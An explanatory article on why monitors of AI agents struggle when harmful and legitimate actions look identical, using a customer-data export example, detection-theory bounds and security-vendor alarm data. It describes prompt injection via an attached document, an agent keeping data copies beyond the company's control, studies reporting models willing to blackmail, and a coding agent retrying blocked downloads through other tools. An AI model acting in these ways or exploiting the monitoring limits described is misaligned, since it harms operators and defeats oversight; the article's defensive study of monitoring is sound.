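# Monitoring AI agents when harmful and legitimate actions look the same

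## How can the same action be harmless or harmful?

An AI agent is a language model that can act as well as write. A company connects the model to email, a database or a command line and gives it a task, and the model chooses which tools to use and in what order. Agents make mistakes, outsiders can trick them, and some users are dishonest. Many organisations therefore have a monitor, which is a person, a program or another AI model that reviews the agent's actions and flags or blocks some of them.

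Harmful actions are easy to spot when hardly any honest task requires them, but hard to spot when agents take the same actions every day for good reasons. For example, an agent has to read passwords to install software, but it would also have to read them to steal them. Employers faced this problem long before AI, when staff misused access they needed for their jobs.

### One export, five explanations

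Take a software company whose support department uses an agent for customer questions and clerical work. The agent can read the customer database and send email. One afternoon it makes two tool calls (requests to run a program that the company has connected to the model), and the log looks like this:

```
14:02:11  execute_tool  export_records  table=customers  rows=400
14:02:19  execute_tool  send_file  file=export.csv  to=dana@northfield.example
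```

An agent has just sent four hundred customer records to Northfield, outside the company. This could be harmless if Northfield is a survey firm under contract and the support manager asked the agent to send it the records of customers who closed a ticket that month.

The user could also be a thief. A support employee whose friend deals in contact lists asks for the same 400 records in the same polite words. The agent follows instructions from a user who is authorized to give them.

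Or perhaps nobody at the company asked for the export. The agent may have been summarising a customer's ticket when it read an instruction in the attached document to export the records and email them to Dana, whose mail the document's author reads. Models receive instructions and data as one stream of text and sometimes follow a planted instruction as if it came from the user.

The agent may also be pursuing an aim nobody gave it, with no thief or outside attacker involved. Suppose training has left the model with a tendency to keep copies of its work where the company cannot delete them, and it uses the outside mailbox to do so.

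The last explanation is an honest error. The manager meant to send the file to the survey firm but mistyped one letter, and Northfield turns out to be a competitor. *Defining Insider Threats*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), uses almost exactly this accident as an example. Error may well be the most likely of the harmful explanations. In SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026), Carl Windsor, security chief at Fortinet, attributes most data loss by insiders to routine negligence, such as emailing a file to the wrong address, though this is based on one vendor's experience and not a count of incidents.

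The two log lines are the same, to the character, in all five cases.

### What a monitor sees, and how to score it

The observable is the part of an action that the operator shows the monitor, which here is a command, its arguments and a target. Context is everything outside the action that affects its meaning, such as who asked for it, what the ticket contained and whether a contract with Northfield exists.

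Ordinary logs record little context. The example loosely follows OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* lists "execute_tool" among the operations to record, and OpenTelemetry has fields for a call's identifier and input parameters, which are enough to reconstruct the two lines. But OpenTelemetry leaves out the documents an agent retrieves unless the operator opts in, and even then it requires only an identifier and a relevance score for each document. A log could therefore meet the standard and still omit the sentence that caused the export.

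A newsletter from the company TinyFish points out that the conventions also lack fields for who authorised an agent and whether policy allowed a given call, although they have one for which agent ran. According to the newsletter, this is because the conventions suit a developer looking for bugs, who has little need for that information. An operator can give a monitor far more than the conventions cover, up to the whole conversation and the model's written reasoning.

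Four measures describe how well a monitor uses the information it has. Suppose the company later learned which of a year's exports were harmful. The first measure, the detection rate, is the share of harmful exports that the monitor flagged. The second, the false-positive rate, is the share of benign exports that it flagged. A monitor that flags everything has a perfect detection rate and the worst possible false-positive rate, so neither rate is very informative alone.

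The base rate is the share of all exports that were harmful, and a better monitor does not change it. Precision is the share of flagged exports that were harmful, which is what the person answering the alarms cares about. It is easy to confuse with the detection rate, the share of harmful exports that were flagged. If thefts are rare enough, a monitor can catch nearly all of them and still produce mostly false alarms.

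All four measures can be calculated only after someone has sorted the exports into harmful and benign. The manager's request and the employee's theft are easy to classify. The mistyped address is harder to classify because the company suffered a real loss, but nobody acted maliciously.

### Permission, intent and harm

People who call an action "bad" may mean that it broke the rules, that someone intended harm by it, or that it caused harm. An action can be bad in one of these senses but not another, as an American criminal case shows.

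*Van Buren v. United States*, a 2021 U.S. Supreme Court case, concerned Nathan Van Buren, a Georgia police sergeant who searched a law enforcement database for money. As part of an FBI test, a man named Andrew Albo offered him around $5,000 to look up the licence plate of a woman Albo had supposedly met and find out whether she was an undercover officer. Van Buren ran the plate from his patrol car with his own valid credentials, though he knew from his training that personal use of the database was against the rules. In a log, his search would have looked like a routine plate check.

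Prosecutors charged him under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal anti-hacking law that makes it a crime to exceed "authorized access" to a computer. A jury convicted him, the trial court sentenced him to 18 months in prison, and the appeals court agreed that he had broken the Act. The Supreme Court reversed that decision by a vote of six to three (*No. 19-783*).

The U.S. Computer Fraud and Abuse Act defines the offence as using authorised access to obtain information that one "is not entitled so to obtain", and much of the Supreme Court's opinion in Van Buren v. United States is about the word "so". The Court gives the example of an employee who can open Folder Y but not Folder X. On Van Buren's reading, taking information from Folder X violates the Act and taking it from Folder Y does not, whatever the motive. On the Government's reading, the employee could lawfully take a document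 from Folder Y to prepare for a meeting, but would commit a crime by taking the same document to help with a job application to a competitor.

The majority sided with Van Buren. It held that "so" refers to the one manner of obtaining information the definition has already mentioned, which is through a computer the person may use. The word does not bring in every written limit that an employer or website places on the purpose of access. The test is therefore a "gates-up-or-down inquiry", in which a person either can or cannot enter a given part of the system.

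The Court also noted that Congress had removed the 1984 law's express reference to the purposes of access. It added that the Act's definitions of damage and loss concern technological harms such as corrupted files, and Van Buren's search had not harmed the database. The Government's reading would also have made it a crime for employees to read the news on a work computer against company policy. By the majority's account, Justice Thomas argued in dissent that whether someone is entitled to information depends on the circumstances and on having proper grounds.

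The dissent is arguably the better guide to monitoring. The majority was deciding what one statute punishes, and it said at the outset that Van Buren had "plainly flouted" his department's policy. Permission therefore has two layers: technical access and the rules about how that access may be used. Van Buren had access, but his purpose broke the rules. The support agent is in the same position, because its database connection does nothing to enforce the rule "share customer data only with our contractors."

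Van Buren's intent and the harm he did are also hard to classify. He acted for money, which is an improper purpose but not quite a wish to hurt anyone. Still, telling a paying acquaintance whether a woman is an undercover officer could easily get her hurt. The FBI had created the plate entry itself, so the search seems to have exposed nobody. Roughly the reverse happened in July 2026. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, reported a break-in to law enforcement and then learned that it came from OpenAI models under test. Its chief executive saw "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

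The five exports come out like this:

| Explanation | Was it permitted? | Did anyone intend harm? | Did it do harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager's request | Yes | No | No |
| Employee's theft | Access yes, purpose no | Yes, the employee | Yes |
| Planted instruction | Access yes, but nobody with authority asked | Yes, the document's author | Yes |
| Aim nobody gave | Access yes, but nobody with authority asked | Only if a model's aim counts as intent | Yes, the company has lost control of the data |
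| Mistyped address | The export yes, the recipient no | No | Yes |

Intent is the hardest factor for a monitor to use. When an agent follows a planted instruction, the only person who means harm does not work for the company and may never have logged in to any of its systems. When an agent pursues an aim that no one assigned, there may be no person who means harm.

A monitor's precision depends on what the company wants to catch, even when the monitor and the log stay the same. If the monitor flags data sent to a mistyped address, a company that wants to stop leaks will count the flag as a success, but a company looking for thieves will count it as a false positive.

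### Why an agent counts as an insider

Security researchers would call Van Buren an insider. CISA defines an insider as anyone who has or had authorised access to an organisation's resources, or knowledge of them. The insider threat is that such a person will use that access, "wittingly or unwittingly", to do harm. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, defines *insider threat* in nearly the same words. The term "insider" therefore describes a person's position and implies nothing about their character. CISA includes careless and accident-prone people as well as malicious ones, and contractors as well as employees.

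The U.S. Supreme Court used "inside hackers" in a narrower sense, to mean people who have permission to use a computer but enter a part of it that is closed to them. Van Buren won his case because he had not done this.

Insider threats have their own name because the usual defences are designed to keep people out, and insiders already have access. Most of the people being monitored are authorised users doing their jobs. Mika Aalto, who runs the security company Hoxhunt, told SecureWorld that the search is for "needles in boxes of needles". Rex Booth, security chief at SailPoint, said that when someone uses legitimate credentials, it is very hard to tell malice from a simple mistake or from an account that an outsider has taken over.

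Booth counts AI agents as insiders, as do some people at security vendors. Morey Haber, an adviser at the vendor BeyondTrust, extends the term in Security Magazine to agents "operating with delegated privileges". In *Most companies count AI agents as insiders*, Pogorelec (2026) reports on a survey of 600 security chiefs by Trellix, another vendor. Official guidance has been slower to do so. CISA revised its guide to insider threats on 9 September 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the new material on AI covers the use of AI to manipulate or deceive people, but it leaves out agents that hold their own access.

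The label has a better argument behind it than its popularity with vendors. *AI Security Priorities*, a research agenda from July 2026, observes that agents, like insiders, receive broad access with granular permissions. Anyone who can influence an agent therefore gains a capable actor already inside the organisation, as the author of the planted instruction did. The agenda adds that agents, like outside attackers, could also act at significant scale.

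Some AI researchers use the word more narrowly, for an agent that turns against the people it works for. The AI company Anthropic used it this way in *Agentic Misalignment*, a 2025 study that tested 16 models, according to a post by the blogger Simon Willison. Passages of the study that appear in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) compare such a model to a "previously-trusted coworker" who begins to work against the company. These passages also report that models from every major provider tested showed at least some willingness to do harm, including blackmail and corporate espionage, when they had enough autonomy and met obstacles to their goals. These were experiments, and Anthropic wrote at the time that it knew of no such case in real use.

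*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) reserves the term "agentic insider threat" for an agent that acts against human intent without an outside adversary, but behaves correctly in every test before deployment. The survey's conclusion that no such test can detect these agents follows from that definition and isn't evidence of how common they are.

The broad sense is more useful for monitoring because it covers all five exports. The narrow sense covers only the export by an agent with an aim of its own, and a monitor reading the log cannot determine in advance which case it is looking at. The comparison with employees is weaker on motive. CISA lists grievances over missed promotions, bonuses and dismissals among the reasons people turn on their employers, and a manager can sometimes see such grievances coming. An agent has no career, so it has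 no grievances of this kind. It may also take instructions from hundreds of people in a day, so the motive behind an export can belong to any of them.

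## When can no monitor tell the two apart?

Evidence helps a monitor only if it is more common in harmful cases than in benign ones, or less common. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, makes this exact. It is simplest in terms of odds, which here means the number of harmful exports for every benign one:

```
odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio
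```

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence in a harmful case divided by its probability in a benign case. If the two probabilities are equal, the ratio is 1, and the evidence doesn't change the odds that the case is harmful. The monitor then has to rely on the base rate, as would a more sophisticated detector with the same evidence.

The ratio for the Northfield log lines depends on how often each kind of export produces them, so it isn't necessarily 1 just because the lines are identical in all five explanations. If thieves often chose round numbers such as 400 rows and managers seldom did, the lines would be evidence against the user, even though an honest manager could also have produced them.

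### Two signals, with invented figures

Suppose 1 export in 10,000 is harmful (all figures here are invented), so the odds of harm start at 1 to 9,999. Staff normally open a support ticket before they export anything. The ticket is missing in 90% of harmful exports and 5% of benign ones, a ratio of 18. A missing ticket raises the odds of harm to 18 to 9,999, a probability of about 1 in 556.

The monitor then checks whether the company has ever sent anything to this recipient. The recipient is new in 50% of harmful exports and 1% of benign ones, a ratio of 50. The odds rise to 900 to 9,999, or a probability of about 8%. The same calculation in counts, for a million exports:

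| Exports | Harmful | Benign | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 999,900 | 1 in 10,000 |
| No ticket | 90 | 49,995 | about 1 in 556 |
| No ticket and a new recipient | 45 | about 500 | about 8% |

Multiplying 18 by 50 is correct only if the two signals are independent within each group. Benign exports without a ticket must be as likely as other benign exports to go to a new recipient, and the same must hold among harmful exports. This condition often fails in offices. For example, managers might skip the ticket when an outside auditor needs data in a hurry, and these rushed requests might account for every benign export to a new recipient. The recipient would then be new in 20% of the benign exports that lack a ticket. When the ticket is missing, a new recipient would multiply the odds of harm by only 2.5, and the probability of harm would be about 1 in 223. A monitor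 that multiplied 18 by 50 would overstate that probability by a factor of about eighteen.

Multiplying can also understate how suspicious the combination is. If the company requires a ticket for every new recipient, hardly any benign export will have both a new recipient and no ticket. To account for this, the company has to measure how common new recipients are among exports without a ticket, separately for benign and harmful ones, but examples of harmful exports are scarce.

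### A ceiling on every monitor

There is also a limit on how well any monitor can do with a given observable. It depends on the total variation distance, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Take any set of possible logs, such as all logs that show more than 300 rows. Some share of harmful exports falls in this set, and some share of benign exports. The distance is the largest gap between these shares that any choice of set can produce. With P for harmful exports and Q for benign ones:

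```
TV(P, Q) = the largest value of |P(A) − Q(A)| over all sets A of logs
```

The distance is 0 if each log is as likely in one kind of export as in the other, and 1 if the two kinds never produce the same log.

The limit follows in a few lines. A monitor with a fixed rule flags some set of logs, F. Its detection rate is P(F) and its false-positive rate is Q(F). F is one of the sets in the definition, so:

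```
detection rate − false-positive rate = P(F) − Q(F) ≤ TV(P, Q)
```

A monitor that decides partly at random is a mixture of fixed rules, so its gap is an average of theirs and cannot exceed the largest. The limit does not depend on how the monitor works, so it applies to a keyword filter, a human analyst and the best AI model. A monitor reaches the limit if it flags exactly those logs whose likelihood ratio is above 1. The share of harmful cases missed and the share of benign cases flagged must add up to at least 1 − TV, a result that *Where's the liability in the Generative Era?* (2025) cites as Le Cam's lemma.

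If the signals in the invented example are independent, the distance is 0.89. The monitor reaches it by clearing only exports that have both a ticket and a familiar recipient. It catches 95% of harmful exports and flags about 6% of benign ones.

Many monitors produce a score, and the operator chooses the threshold above which a case gets flagged. The ROC curve plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate at every threshold. The area under it, or AUROC, is the probability that a random harmful case scores higher than a random benign one (counting ties as half), so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. At any false-positive rate, the detection rate can be at most that rate plus TV, and it can never exceed 1. The curve therefore lies on or below a line that starts at height TV, rises at 45 degrees and goes flat when it reaches 1. The area under that line gives the bound:

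```
AUROC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2
```

Sadasivan and colleagues proved in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) that the distance between two distributions limits how well any detector can distinguish them. They studied AI-written and human text, but the result holds for any two distributions. At a total variation distance of 0.1, the best possible AUROC is 0.595, only slightly better than chance (0.5).

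They also point out that ordinary standards are demanding. A detector that catches 90% of cases with a 1% false-positive rate needs a distance of at least 0.89, and even that may not be enough. The invented example has this distance, yet a monitor held to a 1% false-positive rate would catch only about 54% of harmful exports. Much of the detection in this example comes from flagging exports that merely lack a ticket, and 5% of benign exports also lack one.

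The variety of benign work makes the problem harder. Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, considers university detectors that must judge an essay without knowing how the student normally writes. Garland's illustrative figures also apply to agents. Suppose a tenth of a company's honest exports come from agents that handle odd one-off requests, and that these exports are within a distance of 0.05 of harmful ones. A monitor that catches 80% of harmful exports must then flag at least 75% of the honest exports in this group. That is 7.5% of all honest exports, in addition to any it flags outside the group. Garland recommends richer evidence, such as drafts, an oral defence or several essays by the same student, because a better detector working from the single essay would face the same trade-off.

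### More processing or more evidence

Adding steps to a weak monitor, such as a summary of the log, a risk score, or a second model that checks the first one's verdict, does not raise the limit if every step starts from the same log. Suppose a program turns each log into a summary. Any set of summaries corresponds to the set of logs that produce them, so any gap between harmful and benign summaries was already a gap between harmful and benign logs. The distance shrinks if the summary drops a detail that mattered, and it can never grow. This is a case of the data-processing inequality. *From Blackwell Dominance in Large Samples to Renyi Divergences and Back Again* (2019) explains that applying the same mapping to two distributions can only make them more similar.

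Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, reaches a similar conclusion about groups of monitors. An extra monitor helps the group distinguish more inputs only if it can tell apart two inputs that all the existing monitors confuse. Ten models that read only the same two log lines still can't distinguish actions that produce identical lines.

Extra processing can still be worthwhile, because a monitor may perform far below its limit. In *The Oversight Gap*, Xu (2026) measured this shortfall with a test in which the total variation distance was known exactly. In the test, an assistant serves several customers, and one of them asks for a personal detail such as a delivery address. The assistant replies with either that customer's detail or another customer's. In the hardest version, a coin toss decides which of two interchangeable values belongs to whom, so the reply is equally likely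 with and without a leak, and the distance is 0. In the easiest version, every leaked value has the wrong type, such as a blood group given as a delivery address, so the distance is 1.

Xu tested nine language models as monitors. The most capable were GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, which are now old. Each model's score was the average of the share of leaks it blocked and the share of clean replies it approved. At distance 0, every model scored about 50%, and no monitor can do better. At distance 1, a 20-line program scored 100%, while the models averaged only 60.9%. Xu then added a sentence to the instructions asking whether the value was the right kind for the field. For the seven models tested both ways, the average at distance 1 rose from 58.9% to 83.8%. The added sentence made no difference at distance 0. Newer models might well not need this hint at distance 1, but they would still score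 about 50% at distance 0.

New evidence did help in the hard version, but the models also had to be told how to use it. When Xu gave six of the models the customer's true stored value and told them to compare it with the reply, all six scored 100%. When they had the stored value but no instruction to compare, they averaged 68.2%.

In *The Agent Knew*, Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026) built pairs of tasks for agents that are identical except for one fact, which decides whether an action is authorised. In one task, an agent needs an access token to export sales figures and finds one in a configuration file, with a note that the token belongs to a colleague and is not to be shared. If the agent uses the token, the command contains the token's characters but not its owner's name, which is in the file the agent opened a step earlier.

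The AUROC was between 0.48 and 0.51, which is chance, for violations that agents committed before they had seen the deciding fact, and between 0.77 and 0.95 for violations they committed afterward. Fayyazi and colleagues also tested the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text), which ordinary logs do not contain. A simple classifier that read these just before the agent wrote its command reached an AUROC of 0.94. Activations give new evidence to a monitor that sees only the command, but they seem to add little for one that can read everything the agent has read and written. In the preregistered comparisons at that moment, the classifier did not beat monitors that read the text. Activations also cannot reveal a fact that the agent has not yet seen, because the model computes them from what it has read.

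### What a single run can show

A monitor usually judges one run at a time, where a run is one execution of a system from start to finish. In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider (2000) worked out which rules a monitor can enforce by watching a run step by step and halting it before it breaks the rule. Whether a run breaks the rule must depend on that run alone. A breach must also show after a finite number of steps, since the monitor can't observe later ones. Computer scientists call such rules safety properties.

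Schneider's example is a ban on sending messages after reading a file. The monitor only has to track whether the system has read a file and, if it has, halt any attempt to send. A similar ban on sending data after an export would stop all five Northfield exports, including the manager's. Even if enforced perfectly, the rule doesn't distinguish theft from legitimate work.

*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) gives an example of a finer rule, which requires approval for an object before any irreversible action on it. If the log recorded approvals, such a rule could separate the manager's export from the one that began with a planted instruction. However, a forged approval would satisfy the rule, and the paper acknowledges that finer rules depend on parts of the record that an attacker may be able to write into.

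A monitor cannot check some rules by looking at one run at a time. An information-flow rule, for example, limits what an outsider can learn about a secret from a system's outputs. Whether an output gives a secret away depends on what the output would have been if the secret had been different, which a single run doesn't show. Schneider concluded that a monitor of single runs can't enforce this rule exactly. It can only enforce a stricter rule that also forbids some harmless runs.

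In *Hyperproperties* (2009), Clarkson and Schneider developed a general theory of hyperproperties, which are rules that apply to a whole set of runs. One of their examples is a requirement that the mean response time over all runs stay below one second. A single slow run doesn't show whether a system meets that requirement.

*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) applies the theory to AI agents as part of a formal account of purpose. Its example is a scheduling assistant that may tell outsiders when its user is free, but not why the user is busy. Suppose the user is free on Tuesday and Thursday, and the assistant offers Tuesday. In another run, the free slots are the same, but one of the busy slots is a confidential job interview instead of an ordinary meeting, and the assistant offers Thursday. Both offers are proper. But if the interview changed the offer, the assistant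 is leaking information about it, and someone who knew the pattern could work out that there was an interview.

Pandey and colleagues prove that a monitor that checks one run at a time and never raises a false alarm will miss every violation of this kind. Each run is compliant on its own, so flagging any of them would be a false alarm. The monitor could block every offer made after the assistant has read the reasons in the calendar, but the assistant would be useless for scheduling. In their tests, nine language models approved nearly all the individual actions but flagged the problem when they saw both runs together. None of the six existing guardrails they surveyed compares runs.

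The second run has to actually happen. When Xu asked models to imagine what the assistant would have replied if the other customer's data had been different, and to compare that with the actual reply, the models scored 50.4%. When Xu ran the assistant again with different data and showed them the result, they scored 90.0%. The imagined value matched the true one only 1.2% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing, because the models usually repeated the value they had already seen.

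A monitor may need many reruns, though, because agents vary from one run to the next even when nothing relevant has changed. According to Xu, the number of reruns needed to detect a difference grows with the inverse square of its size, so halving the difference quadruples the number of reruns, and a difference of 0.01 takes on the order of 10,000. The monitor's accuracy also depends on which part of the output it compares. Xu's monitors missed 98.6% of the leaks outside the requested field when they compared only that field, but flagged 75.7% of clean traffic when they compared everything.

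In the Northfield case, the company could rerun the agent in a sandbox without the customer's attachment. If the agent reliably stopped exporting the data, the attachment was the cause. A rerun would not distinguish the manager from the dishonest employee. They differ in what they mean to do with the file, but the agent receives the same request from both and behaves the same way.

### Are two cases ever exactly alike?

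One might object that harmful and legitimate exports never look exactly the same in practice. Real exports differ in timing, wording, row counts and the order of the steps, so a good monitor with enough detail should find some difference between the two.

The objection is partly right. Xu warns against assuming that because a harmless system and a harmful one could both have produced a given log, they produce it equally often. A monitor is reduced to chance only if they do, and exact equality is hard to achieve even on purpose. In an early version of Xu's test, the leaked value was the larger or later one in 25 of 28 comparable pairs, although two leading language models had checked the test and found nothing wrong. Some of the models being tested had been exploiting this pattern, and Xu had to withdraw several findings. The pattern was an accident of how Xu had written the examples, so it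 would not have helped a monitor in real use.

A real difference may also be too small to matter, and differences of the same size can vary in usefulness. A distance of 0.1 could mean that one thief in ten makes a mistake no honest employee ever makes. A monitor could then catch a tenth of thefts with no false alarms, which would be well worth having. But 0.1 could also mean that 55% of thefts and 45% of honest exports happen after lunch. Knowing that an export happened after lunch would then raise the probability of theft only from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 8,200, a likelihood ratio of about 1.2. Experiments are needed to find out whether intent produces differences of the more useful kind.

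*On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) shows that two sources which are nearly indistinguishable on one sample become easy to tell apart given enough independent samples. An employee who steals a few records every day for a year may therefore give a monitor enough samples to detect the theft, while one who takes 400 records in a single afternoon gives it only one. Independence matters as much here as it did for the tickets, because a hundred exports by the same script at the same hour are closer to one piece of evidence than to a hundred. An adversary who knows what normal work looks like can also choose to imitate it.

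## How many alarms are false when harm is rare?

When harm is rare enough, even a good monitor raises mostly false alarms. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) gives the arithmetic for software that detects computer break-ins.

Axelsson imagined an office with a few dozen computers and about as many users. The computers write 1,000,000 log records a day. Intruders make two attempts a day, and each attempt shows up in about ten records. If every ten records count as one event, there are 100,000 events a day, and the base rate of intrusion attempts is 2 in 100,000. One security officer, who also has other duties, answers the alarms.

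Suppose a detector catches both intrusions and raises a false alarm on 1 benign event in 100,000. The officer gets two true alarms and about one false alarm a day, so precision is about two-thirds. If the detector catches only 70% of intrusions, precision falls a little, to 58%. But if it catches both intrusions and the false-positive rate rises to 1 in 1,000, the officer gets 100 false alarms a day and precision drops to 2%. Axelsson concluded that a detector's main limit is how well it suppresses false alarms, not how well it recognises intrusions. In the published tests Axelsson reviewed, several detectors had false-positive rates ten to a thousand times too high for this office, though a few came close to the target.

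The base-rate fallacy is judging a test result by the test's accuracy while ignoring how rare the condition is. If 1 person in 10,000 has a disease, and a test is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of having the disease.

### A million sessions a day

Here is the same calculation for AI agents, with invented figures. An operator runs a million agent sessions a day, of which 10 are harmful. Its monitor flags 90% of the harmful sessions and 1% of the harmless ones.

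```
true alarms:    10 × 0.90         = 9
false alarms:   999,990 × 0.01    ≈ 10,000
precision:      9 / 10,009        ≈ 0.09%, or 1 in 1,112
```

A perfect detection rate would add one true alarm a day and leave the 10,000 false ones. For half the alarms to be true, the monitor could raise only 9 false ones, which means a false-positive rate of about 9 in a million. The table keeps the detection rate at 90% and changes only the false-positive rate:

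| False-positive rate | False alarms a day | True alarms a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 10,000 | 9 | 0.09% |
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | 9 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | about 100 | 9 | 8% |
| 0.001% | about 10 | 9 | 47% |
| 0.0009% (9 in a million) | 9 | 9 | 50% |

An alarm from the original monitor has a likelihood ratio of 90. To reach even odds, the ratio would have to be about 100,000.

Overall accuracy hides the problem. The monitor in the example classifies 99% of sessions correctly, but a monitor that never raises an alarm would classify 99.999% correctly. Axelsson similarly noted that when intrusions are this rare, the absence of an alarm is almost always correct, however bad the detector is.

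In *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, Beno (2026), whose company Agent Approve works on approvals for agent actions, tested AI models as monitors on synthetic actions by coding agents. One model at first interrupted 30.6% of 252 harmless actions. After Beno added examples of what each rule did and did not cover, it interrupted 4.8%, and its detection rate rose from 89.3% to 98.2%. That false alarm rate is still more than 5,000 times 9 in a million. The comparison is rough, since the test actions may be harder to judge than everyday work, and 252 actions are far too few to measure a rate near 9 in a million.

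Beno's figures are also per action, and a session can contain many actions. If a monitor wrongly flags 1% of benign actions, and its errors are independent, it will flag 63% of benign sessions that are 100 actions long. Keeping the false alarm rate per session at 9 in a million would require a rate per action of about 9 in 100 million. Axelsson called this the unit-of-analysis problem and left it open. In practice errors cluster, because a monitor that wrongly flags one command will probably flag similar ones, so the real share of sessions flagged would be lower than 63%.

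A classifier can do very well in testing and still raise many false alarms in use. Stamp (2022), in *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning*, trained classifiers to spot commands that misuse programs built into Windows. In testing, they averaged 99.8% precision and a 99.0% detection rate. On live commands from client computers, they raised far more false alarms than expected, which Stamp later traced to the base rate. Malicious examples had been scarce, so Stamp had used synthetic ones to balance the data. If half the test data were malicious, those averages imply a false-positive rate of roughly 0.24%, or about 2,400 false alarms per million harmless commands. Stamp advised against letting any such classifier raise alarms without further filtering.

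An operator can raise precision by monitoring only the sessions where harm is most likely. Suppose only 10,000 of the million sessions touch customer data, and all 10 harmful ones are among them. A monitor that looks only at these would raise 9 true alarms and about 100 false ones, for a precision of 8%. Precision rises because access to customer data is itself evidence of harm, since it is 100 times as common among harmful sessions as among all sessions. But the operator has to be right about where the harm is, because the monitor would miss any harmful session outside the 10,000.

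Nobody knows the real base rate for AI agents, and it depends on what counts as harm. If 1 session in 100 were harmful, the monitor in the example would have a precision of 48%, and most of the difficulty would disappear. Axelsson expected log data to grow faster than intrusions, which would lower the base rate. Agents could well lower it too, because they add a lot of ordinary activity.

### What sets off alarms on AI agents

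Two security companies have published records of alarms from computers where people use AI agents. One of them, Sophos, sells software that blocks actions matching rules written to catch intruders. Its report *When AI agents look like attackers* (July 2026) counts the Windows computers on which coding agents such as Claude Code, Cursor and OpenAI's Codex set off these blocks during seven days in June 2026.

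Access to stored credentials made up 56.2% of these blocks, and running code in suspicious ways made up 28.8%. Another 4.1% involved programs that few other computers run, and none of those that Sophos examined appeared malicious.

The rule that causes the most credential blocks fires when a program decrypts login data saved by a web browser, which thieves do to take over accounts. In Sophos's example, Claude Code was using a popular add-on that lets an agent operate a browser, and the add-on decrypted the data as part of that work. Sophos considers this almost certainly benign.

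In another case, Codex tried to download a Python installer from the official website. It used a built-in Windows tool that intruders also use to fetch their own software, so Sophos blocked it. Codex tried several variations, and about ten minutes later it switched to a second built-in tool, which Sophos also blocked. Security staff used to take this kind of persistence as a sign of a live attacker, since a simple script gives up when it fails. Harmless agents now persist routinely, so the behaviour has a lower likelihood ratio and is weaker evidence of an attack.

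Sophos published shares but no totals, so its data can't show what fraction of ordinary agent work gets blocked. The Hacker News also cautioned that a week of one vendor's data is "not an industry census."

The second set of records is much larger. Fishbein (2026), in *When the Whole Company Adopts AI*, reviewed about 16.9 million alarms for Intezer, a company that sells software for sorting them. About 73,000 of these, or 0.43%, were related to AI, and Fishbein divided them into three groups:

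| Group | Share of AI-related alarms | Typical case |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 94.1% | A coding agent doing ordinary work matches an old rule |
| Genuine risk | 5.8% | A user has told the agent to stop asking for permission |
| Real attacks | 0.02% | A phishing email uses an AI company's name as bait |

Only about 15 of the 73,000 alarms were for real attacks, and no organisation's own agent carried out any of the confirmed attacks. If a company had used these alarms only to find its own agents working against it, all 73,000 would have been false.

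Severity ratings were a poor guide to which alarms to read first, because some false alarms had serious labels. Anthropic's genuine desktop installer set off ransomware warnings at several customers. At one customer, a single rule produced 55% of all the AI-related alarms rated "critical" because a coding agent was setting up its working environment.

AI-related alarms rose by 685% between February and June 2026. The most likely reason is that more staff were using agents, but the count alone doesn't rule out heavier use by the same people.

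Both samples come from the companies' own customers, and both companies have products to sell. Intezer in particular benefits if buyers believe that most alarms are noise that software can clear. Intezer counted an alarm as noise when it found a legitimate explanation, so it could have dismissed cases where a planted instruction led an agent to do something that looked like normal development work. Because both companies started from alarms, neither can say how much harm its rules missed. The 0.02% measures the precision of the alarms, not the base rate of attacks among everything that agents do.

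The same pattern appears outside AI. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues studied network alarms at a University of Illinois supercomputing centre. Between December 2020 and July 2022, the centre's monitoring tool raised 14.4 million alarms, of which 1,114, about 0.01%, came from successful attacks. Failed attacks accounted for 27%. Another 49% were "benign triggers", where the rule matched correctly but the activity had a legitimate reason. The researchers could not explain the rest.

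Even the 0.01% makes detection look more frequent than it was, because a single break-in in November 2021 set off 1,101 alarms and probably accounts for nearly all of the 1,114. That break-in set off no alarms until the attacker was inside.

### What false alarms cost

The most obvious problem with false alarms is the time they take. In *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*, Layman and Roden (2023) had volunteers, many of them students, each judge 50 simulated alarms about logins from two distant cities. The group that saw 43 false alarms spent an average of 21.4 seconds on each alarm, compared with 15.6 seconds for the group that saw 25 false alarms.

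Reviewing the 10,009 daily alarms in the worked example at 21.4 seconds each would take about 60 hours, so seven or eight people would need to work full time to find nine harmful sessions. An agent's trajectory would probably take much longer to judge than these logins, which came with six pieces of information and a guide to interpreting them.

The Illinois centre's team of nine was left with about 13,764 alarms a day, or roughly 1,500 each, after its systems had automatically dealt with the most clear-cut ones. In the November 2021 break-in, the first alarm came within about two minutes of the attacker getting in, but an analyst did not recognise the attack until three and a half hours later. Yang and colleagues also found that 4 of the 11 successful attacks between 2018 and 2022 could not be detected from the network alarms.

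It is harder to measure whether false alarms make people worse at recognising true ones. When Axelsson wrote, nobody had tested this experimentally in computer security. Axelsson guessed, from research on operators in power stations and factories, that a security officer would stop trusting a system well before half its alarms were false, even if the officer had time to check them all.

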